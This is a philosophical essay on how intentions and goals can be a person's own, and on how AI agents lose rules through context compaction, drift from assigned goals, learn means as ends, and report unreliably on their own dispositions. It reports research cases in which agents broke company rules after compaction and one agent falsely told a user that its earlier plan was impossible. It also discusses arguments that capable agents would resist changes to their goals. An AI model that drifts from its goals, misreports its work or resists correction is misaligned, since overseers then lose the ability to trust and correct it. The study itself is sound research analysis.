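Howard Sobel suggested that a person with a "hyperautonomous" mind might make a decision irrevocable by force of will, as if she had handcuffed herself to the stove to keep from answering the door. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, objects that she is in control only until she decides. Afterwards she merely can't do otherwise, which isn't the same as intending. Mintoff also considers a decision that keeps her from thinking about the reasons against it. She would still plan around it and act on it, so it could function as an intention. Mara's rule is a little like this, since Mara can't consider what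 she has forgotten. Whether the rule is her own may then depend on how she feels about it now or on how she came to have it.

### Present endorsement or an acceptable history

Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her present attitude toward it. People have desires about their desires. One drug addict wants his craving to move him, while another takes the same drug but wishes it didn't. The craving is the first addict's own in a way that it isn't the second's. Frankfurt later added that a person can identify with a desire without reflecting at length, as long as she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. On his view, how she came to have or endorse the desire doesn't matter.

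John Christman objected in 1991 that a person can be satisfied with a desire because someone has manipulated her into being satisfied. He proposed that a desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. He also required that her reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that stop people from examining themselves. In later work he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire in light of its history.

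Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known case of implanted values. A dean wishes an easygoing philosopher worked as hard as her most industrious colleague. Without her knowledge, he has brainwashers give her the colleague's values and remove any that compete with them. She is surprised by the change, but on reflection she wholeheartedly embraces a life of constant work. Both philosophers now hold the same values and endorse them equally. Mele thinks only the colleague lives by them autonomously, so ownership can't depend on present attitudes alone. On his view, the victim isn't autonomous because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mind and left her practically unable to shed the new values. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves.

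Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator could give someone a new character that was truly hers. He pointed out that circumstances nobody chooses shape everyone, so an origin outside a person's control isn't enough to make a value alien to her. This seriously challenges Christman and Mele, who need to explain how brainwashing differs from growing up. The most promising difference is that a child can usually begin to question what her parents taught her as she gets older, whereas a victim of brainwashing is left with no values from which to question the new ones.

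In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses preferences that nobody implants. The fox who can't reach the grapes decides that he doesn't want them. His preference has adjusted to what is available without his noticing, so Elster considers it less than autonomous. He contrasts it with character planning, in which a person deliberately sets out to change what she wants. Cook describes Nick as a character planner and compares him to someone who practises an activity until she learns to enjoy it. For Elster, a plan to change one's beliefs has to be hidden from oneself, but a plan to change one's wants is more respectable for being open, which makes some sense because a want doesn't have to be true.

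### Three histories for Mara's rule

Mara might have made her rule against lending her car after the crash and forgotten why. She might have absorbed it as a child from a father who never lent his. Or, if hypnosis could do such things, a car-hire firm might have paid a hypnotist to implant it so that her neighbours would have to rent.

| How Mara got the rule | Frankfurt | Christman (1991) | Mele |
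|---|---|---|---|
| She decided, then forgot why | Hers if she is satisfied with it | Hers, because she made the decision willingly | Hers |
| She absorbed it from her father | Hers if she is satisfied with it | Depends on whether she would have resisted his way of teaching it | Hers, if she could question it as she grew up |
| A hypnotist implanted it | Hers if she is satisfied with it | Not hers, because she would have resisted | Not hers, if she also can't shed it |

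Frankfurt's test gives the same answer in every row. That will seem wrong to anyone who thinks the hypnotist wronged Mara by interfering with her will, although Frankfurt could say that the firm wronged her and that the rule is now hers anyway. His test is also easy to pass for someone who has forgotten her reasons. Mara may have no wish to change her rule only because she can't remember anything that would make her want to.

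Christman's 1991 test is hardest to apply to the case of the father. A six-year-old can't assess how her parents are raising her, so we have to ask what an older Mara would think of how she was raised. But the older Mara may approve partly because her father also taught her to admire people who keep their things to themselves. Her approval carries more weight if he explained his rule and let her argue than if he mocked her whenever she shared a toy.

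On Mele's account, much depends on whether Mara could give up the rule. If she lent her car within a minute of hearing about the new policy, even an implanted rule would have left her able to govern herself, much as a catchy advertising slogan does. If she agreed that the rule was pointless but could not help refusing, the hypnotist would have taken away some of that ability. But a decision she made herself could become a habit that was just as hard to break, and its origin would then matter little.

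Mele's exception matters if Mara hired the hypnotist herself. Perhaps she knew she was too soft-hearted to refuse anyone, and asked him to implant the rule and erase her memory of the session. The rule then seems to be hers, like Nick's belief in evolution. Cook notes that someone could treat the younger and older Nicks as different selves, though he has reservations about doing so. On that view, the younger Nick did to the older one roughly what the dean did to the philosopher. It is more natural to say that people may shape their own futures, but that Mara was unwise to leave her later self no way to find out what she had done.

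None of these histories involves sour grapes, since Mara could always have lent her car at her own risk. It would be different if no insurer would cover another driver, the law therefore barred her from lending, and she came to think that lending cars was a nuisance anyway. If the new policy then allowed her to lend and her distaste faded within a few weeks, it had probably been an adjustment to having no choice.

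### What learning the origin should change

Suppose Mara finds the hypnotist's invoice to the car-hire firm. Until then she could infer that she had some reason for her rule, since she doesn't usually make rules without one. She can no longer infer this once she has seen the invoice, but the invoice doesn't show that the rule is bad. Although the firm didn't care about her insurance, her policy might still happen to cover only her. Refusing would then protect her as well as if she had thought of the rule herself. Nietzsche's distinction between the origin of a custom and its present use applies to her rule too.

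How much the discovery should shake her depends on whether the process that gave her the rule was likely to produce good rules. If she chose the rule herself after the crash, she based it on the facts at the time. If it came from her father, he may have based it on a crash of his own, though perhaps under a very different policy. If it came from the hypnotist, it was based only on what the firm wanted. So if she learns that it came from the hypnotist, she should stop trusting it merely because she has it, and look for reasons to keep it as if she were considering it for the first time.

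People don't always waver when they learn where an intention came from. The woman who wrote the wrong date in her appointment book would change her plans as soon as she remembered doing it, and the toxin drinker would change his on reading the letter, because both had relied on a belief that the discovery refuted. Nick isn't troubled, because he believes his plan led him to the truth. His composure is no evidence that he is right. Cook says that an evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could have turned himself into a creationist by the same means, and he would presumably look back just as calmly.

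Reading her policy would tell Mara more than consulting her feelings about the invoice. If the policy covers only her and she keeps the rule for that reason, she will have found her own reason for it, whatever the hypnotist did. But she might instead find that there was no hypnotist, that she made the rule calmly and on good information, and that the rule hasn't protected her from anything since the policy changed.

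## What happens to goals and reasons in AI agents during long tasks?

When an AI agent spends hours writing a program, the software that runs it may replace the record of the first hour with a short summary. The agent may then keep a rule but lose the reason for it, or lose both. Mara can recover her forgotten reason by calling her sister or reading her policy, but the agent may have no person or record to consult.

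### In what sense does an AI agent intend something?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to both people and machines. An agent intends an outcome of its action if an alternative action would have been just as good for it, had the alternative also been certain to bring about that outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't want to water them, so she waters them in order to make them grow.

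An example with invented numbers shows how the definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose growing plants are worth 10 to Alice and the effort of watering takes away 1, so watering is worth 9 and staying indoors is worth 0. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, staying indoors would be worth 10 and she wouldn't water them, so she intends their growth. Watering also wets the path, but if the path were sure to get wet anyway, staying indoors would still be worth 0 and she would still water, so she doesn't intend to wet it. Means count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

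An observer can apply the definition without looking inside the agent, by securing the outcome in some other way and checking whether the agent changes course. Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 this way. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. Similarly, giving a miser a secure income tests whether he hoards for safety.

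The test gives the wrong answer if guaranteeing the outcome also changes something else. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. The added sentence more likely triggered the refusal by making the purpose of the instructions more obvious. Ward and colleagues discuss this case and add that their method assumes that the agent adapts reliably to changes in its situation and that the observer shares the agent's understanding of how the world works. It is unclear how far either assumption holds for language models.

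The definition also omits commitment, the feature of intentions that matters most in a long task. It identifies what an agent is acting for, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, follow an older tradition in AI research and use "intention" to mean a commitment that resists reconsideration. A coding agent has such an intention if it settles on a design and builds it an hour later without choosing again. We can check this by looking at what the agent does. Such judgements remain provisional because researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes.

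### The record an agent works from

A language model retains nothing of its task from one response to the next, so an agent built on one depends on written records much as Shelby in *Memento* depends on his notes. The software around the model, which *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the harness, has to feed the record of the task back to it each time. This record contains the original instructions, the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the results of those actions. A decision the agent makes at nine o'clock affects what it does at noon only if some trace of it remains in this record or in the files the agent is working on.

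A model can take in only so much text at once, and many models become less accurate as the record grows, so harnesses compact the record. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a version in which the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far, then keeps only the original prompt and the summary for the model to continue from. Instructions in the original prompt are preserved word for word, but a decision the agent made along the way, or a rule the user mentioned in passing, is lost unless the summary includes it.

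Whoever writes the summary has to guess what the agent will need later. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that about 90 per cent of compaction failures in coding and web-browsing agents were omissions. Others were distortions. For example, one agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. After it finished the first file, compaction changed the task to removing the function everywhere, so the agent broke the second file. The agent had no way to notice the error, because everything it did afterwards was consistent with the faulty summary.

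In the same study, between 88 and 100 per cent of the observed errors appeared within three steps. That is reassuring for the task the agent is doing when compaction happens, but less so for a standing rule like Mara's. If a summary drops a rule against lending the car, the error won't show until somebody asks to borrow it.

In an experiment in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), a user tells an agent to write for version 3.11 of the programming language Python, not 3.12, because the client hasn't upgraded yet. Suppose the summary retains only "Use Python 3.11". If the user later mentions that the client has upgraded, an agent with the full record can tell that the rule is no longer needed. Like Mara reading her insurer's letter, an agent with only the summary can't tell this from the message, because it no longer has the reason for the rule.

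The other rule is that a program should retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, because the team had tested this after a serious failure. The rule itself vanished after repeated compaction. An agent that has lost it will write code that gives up after three attempts, and the code will look fine to anyone who doesn't remember the tests.

An agent can also acquire a goal that nobody gave it, by continuing a record in which another agent has already gone astray.

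### How often rules disappear

Zahn and Chana wrote a simulated conversation of 88 turns containing 20 project rules, each mentioned once and different from what a programmer would do by default. They had the conversation summarised, added more work, and had the summary summarised again, for up to three rounds. On average over five runs, 91 per cent of the rules survived one round, 62 per cent survived two and 46 per cent survived three. No rules were lost when the full conversation was available. The test used Anthropic's Claude; the paper's main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

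They also compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a short summary and asked Claude about 20 of them. It answered 40 per cent correctly, said it didn't have the information for the rest, and made nothing up. The gaps showed because Claude was asked about the missing facts, but nobody asks an agent about a rule it has lost. An agent that has lost the retry rule can still act without difficulty, so it has no sign that anything is missing, unlike Mele's Al with his corkscrew.

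The downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. By the third round the compression was 31-fold. If that is relative to the original 23,000 characters, the last summary had only about 740 characters for 20 rules and everything else. The paper's results for facts also vary widely. Claude got 40 per cent right after a 37-fold compression in one test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right after a five-fold compression in another. Zahn and Chana also had an interest in showing that summaries do badly, because they are proposing an alternative called Knowledge Objects, a store of separate facts outside the record.

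Their figures show how many rules were left, and Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do once a rule is gone. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran every task three times with each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule, so the results didn't rely on the agent's own account.

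| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full record, including the rule | 0% |
| The record after one compaction | 30% |
| No rule at any point | 47% |

The models varied widely around this average. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 did so 59 per cent of the time. As Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

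Chen's follow-up tests are strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rules throughout a long, uncompacted record, so length alone wasn't the problem. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time, but it never did so when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 also did better with its own summaries, breaking the rules in 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

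Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6. Because of their training, models often refuse to do such things even when no rule in the record forbids it. Compaction didn't weaken rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a harness usually preserves), but it greatly weakened the same rules when they were in a user's message. Woolford and Suzuki cite related research in which instructions like Mara's, about how to work or what not to do, were lost far more often than descriptions of what to build.

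### Losing the goal or losing its object

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls it commitment drift when an agent loses its goal and binding drift when it keeps the goal but loses track of what the goal is about. Mara would show commitment drift if she forgot her rule and lent her car. She would show binding drift if she remembered that she had ruled out lending something but mistakenly refused to lend her bicycle.

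Arjmandi built an agent for playing unfamiliar puzzle games. Ordinary code, not the language model, stores the agent's plan and keeps track of objects, and he could switch off either function. Without the stored plan, the agent departed from its plan at essentially every step, which raised its abandonment score from 0.00 to 1.00. Its score for binding drift, or acting on the wrong object, stayed at 0.00. Switching off the object tracking changed neither score.

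The distinction is useful, but the experiment supports only part of it. To score an agent that had no stored plan, Arjmandi compared its moves with the plan the complete system would have made. The agent never saw this plan, so we would expect it not to follow it. The experiment shows that the agent relied on the store to carry out a plan, but not that it adopted a commitment and later lost it. Binding drift couldn't appear, because other code still caught any action aimed at the wrong object. The result also comes from one game with three runs per condition, one of which gave no usable abandonment score, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of its 52 runs.

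### Drifting while the goal is still in view

Goal drift also occurs in agents whose instructions are still in their context. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents running a simulated investment fund either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order them to adopt it. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in companies that suited the assigned goal. An agent that invested 80 per cent of its budget in such companies without this pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2.

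All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to minimise emissions. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and completely ignore the other goal reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

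In another version, the agent had to pursue profit as a means until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. The longer it had spent making money, the more it drifted from its real goal afterwards. This looks like Mill's account of how money comes to be wanted for itself, and Arike and colleagues present the experiment as a way to look for early signs of such a change. But they also found that agents became more prone to copying patterns as the record grew. An agent whose record is full of oil share purchases may buy more just because it has been buying them, which is closer to habit than to a new end. As with the miser, researchers could tell a habit from a new end by blocking the usual purchases.

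*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Under the same kind of pressure, these models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted. Each newer model continued from that record for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

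When an agent takes over the record of another that has drifted from its task, it doesn't necessarily adopt the other agent's goal. After GPT-4o-mini had pursued lower emissions as a temporary means and failed to switch back to profit, most of the newer models correctly put new money into profitable companies but kept the green shares they had inherited. A new manager might do the same if she assumed that her predecessor had reasons for his purchases. In this version of the experiment, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full.

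The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths pushed it towards treating the sickest first. In this setting, most of the newer models recovered from the drift they inherited from GPT-4o-mini. Sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, and reordering the queue corrects earlier mistakes at once.

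A further experiment comes closer to Mara's situation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for low emissions, without marking the change in the record. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had missed the new instruction or set it aside. The old goal also had outside support, because the models received messages with arguments for profit during this phase. Even so, the result suggests that a record of past actions can sustain a goal after the instruction that set it is gone.

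### Keeping a plan without the reasoning behind it

None of the experiments described so far tests whether an agent still has the reason for a rule it has kept. Zahn and Chana gave reasons for some of their rules but scored only the rules. Chen scored whether agents obeyed, and the drift experiments scored what the agents bought or whom they put first.

Woolford and Suzuki describe the closest case, which they found by chance in the history of a coding session. A user had complained that text copied from a program came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to fix this in the way the user wanted and decided to do so. It recorded the decision only in its reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it acts or replies. Compaction happened before the agent had built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the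 user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

The harness's standard method made such a loss likely, because the model that writes the summary doesn't see the agent's reasoning. An agent often justifies a plan in its reasoning and then states only the plan, so reasons should be at greater risk of being lost than decisions.

The researchers restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three methods. Their own method drops the agent's reasoning but keeps everything it said to the user, in order, and a brief trace of each action. It also lets the agent search the full history. Agents kept to the original plan about twice as often with this method as with either of the others. Without compaction, they kept to it in all 15 runs.

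When Woolford and Suzuki removed access to the earlier reasoning, agents using their method still kept to the plan significantly more often than agents using the alternatives. The plan could therefore survive through the agent's later remarks and actions, without the passage in which the agent had adopted it. The agent then has to work out what it intended from what it did, as Carruthers thinks people always do. In a less formal reading of the agents' later reasoning, the researchers found that agents mostly kept the plan if they had recognised it as their own before returning to the relevant code. Agents that had to work it out again from the code often lost it.

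This is one case, and the researchers' own method did best, though it also did best with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The experiment measured whether an agent carried on with its plan. It did not test whether the agent could say why it had chosen the plan, or whether it would have dropped the plan if the reason no longer applied. Agents could also re-read the code, so one that carried on might have found the original reason again.

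Losing past reasoning often does no harm. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted most of an agent's reasoning after each step, choosing the most predictable passages, but kept its actions and their results. Over 260 tasks, its average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. Reasoning mattered most while a plan or constraint existed only there. The risk that the agent would later have to work something out again, reason further or replan was then 67.3 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent once it had put the plan or constraint into code, files or other results. Some of that gap may arise because agents are usually further along by the time they have written things down.

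These results fit Harman's view that people can discard their reasons for a conclusion once they have reached it. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent may forget anything that doesn't affect how well it can act. By that standard, the reason for "Use Python 3.11" seems disposable while the client stays on the old version, so the agent will have lost it by the time the client upgrades and the reason matters.

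An agent that has lost the reason for a rule can still know when not to apply it, if its memory lists the exceptions. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a format that stores each lesson as a short command, with separate lists of conditions for using and avoiding it. For the Python rule, "Avoid when the client has upgraded" would be enough. But the format admits an exception only if the agent's experience already supports it, so a rule whose reason has always held could easily have no exceptions listed.

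Researchers could adapt Chen's method of editing a summary to test directly how losing a reason affects an agent. Each agent would receive one of two summaries. Both would include the rule "Use Python 3.11", but only one would explain that the client hasn't upgraded. Later, every agent would read in passing that the client has upgraded. If only the agents given the explanation questioned the rule, the missing reason would account for the difference. Researchers should also ask each agent why the rule exists and compare its answer with the original conversation.

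A capable model might do better than Mara in such a test, because it could guess the reason. Programmers usually stay on an old version because something else they depend on requires it, and an agent that guessed this would see why news of an upgrade mattered. It would have more trouble with the rule about seven retries, since the number gives no clue about the tests that produced it. It might also guess wrong and treat the guess as the original reason, as Mara might with her clutch.

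## Can training give an AI a goal whose origin it cannot report?

An agent that loses a reason through compaction once had it in its record, but a trained model may never have had the reason for what it does. Suppose a car-hire firm's insurance covers only the customer who signs for the car. The firm fine-tunes a language model to answer enquiries, which means training an existing model further, in this case on 10,000 sample conversations. In each one an assistant politely refuses to add a second driver, and none of them mentions insurance. The finished model also refuses second drivers, and it still does so a year later, after the firm has bought cover for any driver.

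### What training leaves behind

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to calculate what text comes next. During training, a program repeatedly takes a few examples, works out what slight change to each weight would improve the model's answers to them, and makes those changes. All the examples alter the same weights. If one weight starts at 0.50 and three examples change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02, it ends at 0.54. Nobody could work out from 0.54 what the examples were, or even how many there were. Similarly, the value that a rat stores for pressing a lever does not show which experiences produced it, or how many.

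Models memorise some of their training text and can recite it. But a model that recites a passage may be unable to connect that passage with its own behaviour, just as an adult can know a nursery rhyme by heart without knowing who taught it to her.

Developers can repair a written record by putting a lost rule back into it, as Chen did. The hire firm's model learned to refuse second drivers through training, so the firm has no written rule to restore or delete. It could add an instruction to accept second drivers, and the model might well follow it, but the disposition to refuse would stay in the weights and could return wherever the instruction was missing. Anyone who wanted to know why the model refuses would have to search the firm's files or ask whoever ordered the training.

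### Learning someone else's means as an end

The hire firm chose what to teach, but developers often train an agent by reward and estimate the reward from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can lead an agent to pursue as an end something a person wanted only as a means. A woman who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be looking after her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will cook her more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

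In a common version of the method, people watch two short clips of an agent at work and pick the better one. They choose partly by looking ahead, favouring a clip that ends in a promising position, whereas developers assume that they pick the clip containing more of what they want for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues call the total reward that a person can expect from a position its value. They prove that if people judge single steps by looking ahead, and the developers collect enough choices, the learned reward reproduces the value. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

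Even a little value in the mixture can do great harm. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent moves between three places. It starts at a waiting place, where it receives no reward and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches the means, where it receives a reward of −1 at each step. It can stay there indefinitely or go on to the end, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the waiting place.

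If the chance of getting away is 1 in 100 and the end gives a reward of 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value.

| | Waiting place | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward per step | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, compared with the waiting place | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Learned reward per step | 0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |

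The means has a high value because the end comes next. An agent that stays at the means collects 1.9 in learned reward at every step, while one that keeps going round averages only 1.0. So an agent that maximises the learned reward stays put, and the person who wanted the end gets −1 a step, the worst possible result. The agent would keep going round if value made up only 1 per cent of the mixture; the threshold for staying is just above 2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, will trap the agent if the reward for the end is large enough and the waiting place is hard enough to leave.

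The trouble arises in environments where the agent can't return to the end often but can easily stay at a means that is worth having only for what follows it. Some video games are like this. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level, after which it could earn nothing more. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing her hands for a minute, then for longer, until she is well. An AI that had learned to treat the one-minute successes as rewarding could keep producing them indefinitely, and curing her would end them.

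The proof covers only the three-place example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards won't fit their exact definition of mixing. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful either, since Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to do it without changing which behaviour is best. But the ladder is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

The agent on the ladder looks like Mill's miser, except that the miser once wanted money for what it would buy. The people who chose between the clips wanted the key and saw the ladder as a way to get it, but the agent never wanted the key. In this respect it is closer to the son in Gay's example, who takes on his father's political party.

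Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a means could also become an end within a single AI agent, which they called intrinsification. An agent that first acquired money or computing power to get something else done might come to pursue it for its own sake, as some people do. The evidence since then is suggestive at best. Marklund and colleagues describe a related process, in which the means is an end for the agent from the start. The agents that drifted while running a simulated investment fund may only have been copying their own past purchases. A convincing experiment would test the same agent early and late, each time securing the end in another way. If intrinsification had occurred between the tests, the agent would stop pursuing the means in the first but continue in the second.

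### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, expect a capable agent to resist having its goals changed. A gardening robot that wants tomatoes in August has a reason to make sure it still wants them in July, because otherwise it won't water the plants. The same reasoning seems to work for almost any goal. If they are right, an agent that noticed it was starting to value a means as an end should try to stop the change.

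The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose a robot has the goal of watering the tomatoes. It waters them on Monday, deletes the goal that night and leaves them dry on Tuesday. They call this the timing problem, because there seems to be no time when the robot has a goal and fails to do what it requires. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI agents will drop their goals.

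The natural reply is that the robot went wrong on Monday night, when it still wanted tomatoes in August and knew the plants would die without water, but deleted the only goal that would have made it water them. Throwing away its only watering can that night would also have been irrational, even though the plants didn't go dry until Tuesday. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that a goal is a special kind of means, because by the time the plants die, the robot no longer has a goal that their death defeats.

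That answer misidentifies the fault, because an agent is irrational about means when it neglects them while wanting the end, whether or not it still wants the end when the results come in. The timing problem has more force against an agent that wants only to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time. On Monday, such a robot could give up its goal of getting the tomatoes and count nothing as lost, whereas a robot that wants the tomatoes themselves has a reason to keep wanting them.

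Even if rational agents protect their goals, this is little safeguard against a bad goal from training. An agent can resist only a change it sees coming and can prevent, and a training program alters the agent's weights without its agreement. An agent would also protect whatever goal it had, including a bad one. If the agent on the ladder could plan far enough ahead, it would try to keep its preference for the top rung.

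### What models can say about their dispositions

The hire firm could ask its model whether it adds second drivers. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to use it, and develops a way to train them to report what they have learned. The paper leaves open whether the trained models draw on knowledge of themselves that they couldn't have got from their training data.

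*Looking Inward* (2024) offers evidence that models can know some things about their own behaviour. After training, models predicted features of their own answers to hypothetical questions better than other models trained on the same data did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

However, a model may pass such tests just by giving the response it was trained to give. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers used 500 questions to train Qwen3-8B to start its answers with particular words. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" This question had not appeared in training, but the model learned to give the right word. The researchers allowed it to answer only with one of the 50 words they had used, so a model that simply gave the word it had learned for each question would also have been right.

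Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked for explanations of this kind. They ran nine tests of behaviour on twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its own rates, and asked the same questions about AI agents in general. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the model's behaviour, and 0 would mean no relation.

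| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

So a model's account of itself was no better a guide to its behaviour than its account of AI agents in general, and other models' accounts of themselves did slightly better still. The models weren't all alike, either. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so there was plenty for it to know. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about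 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. (People also give plausible reasons for choices they never made.)

Carruthers thinks people learn their own intentions by observing themselves, as an outsider would. Showing a model the record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, a little below the 0.28 that another model, in the role of outsider, reached from the same record.

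Blandfort and Pawar suggest why *Looking Inward* found more self-knowledge than they did. A feature of a single answer is present in the calculation that produces it, so training can teach a model to report that feature. But no single calculation represents how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. That rate exists only in how the weights make the model respond. They haven't tested this interpretation directly, but it fits the results of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which planted representations of concepts in models' internal activity and checked whether the models' reports about themselves changed accordingly. Models could sometimes detect the planted concepts, which shows a limited awareness of their present state that doesn't extend to their habits.

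Betley's models may also have had an easier task. They had been fine-tuned on one behaviour, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about tendencies that models had acquired incidentally. If so, the hire firm's model has a fair chance of correctly reporting that it doesn't add second drivers. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

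### Naming a disposition and knowing its origin

A model that reports "I don't add second drivers" has named its disposition, but not how it acquired the disposition or what the refusals were meant to achieve. Mara could name her disposition but not the purpose of her refusals, and a model's position can be worse than hers.

Suppose a second hire firm refuses extra drivers because they keep losing the spare keys. By coincidence, it produces the same 10,000 conversations, word for word, and trains the same model on them with the same settings. The two models end up with identical weights, so if they are asked under identical conditions why they refuse extra drivers, they will give the same answers equally often. If both say "insurance", the first firm's model is right, but only by luck. No improvement in introspection would help, because nothing in the training distinguished one firm's reason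 from the other's.

The same argument applies to parts of the rule's origin. If one firm's staff wrote the conversations and the other firm had an AI system write them, neither model can report which method its firm used. Both can correctly report that training gave them the rule, but they could infer that from general knowledge about language models. Training can therefore give an AI a goal whose rationale it cannot report and whose origin it can describe only in outline.

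A model can learn more of its history if developers tell it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. A model trained on the constitution can report what its developers wanted, much as Mara could learn about her rule from her sister. It would know this from being told, without remembering any of the training.

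A model doesn't always describe itself the way its training documents describe it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and then asked them about their beliefs. The models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a child can describe her family's principles accurately without yet holding them.

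### Training with reasons

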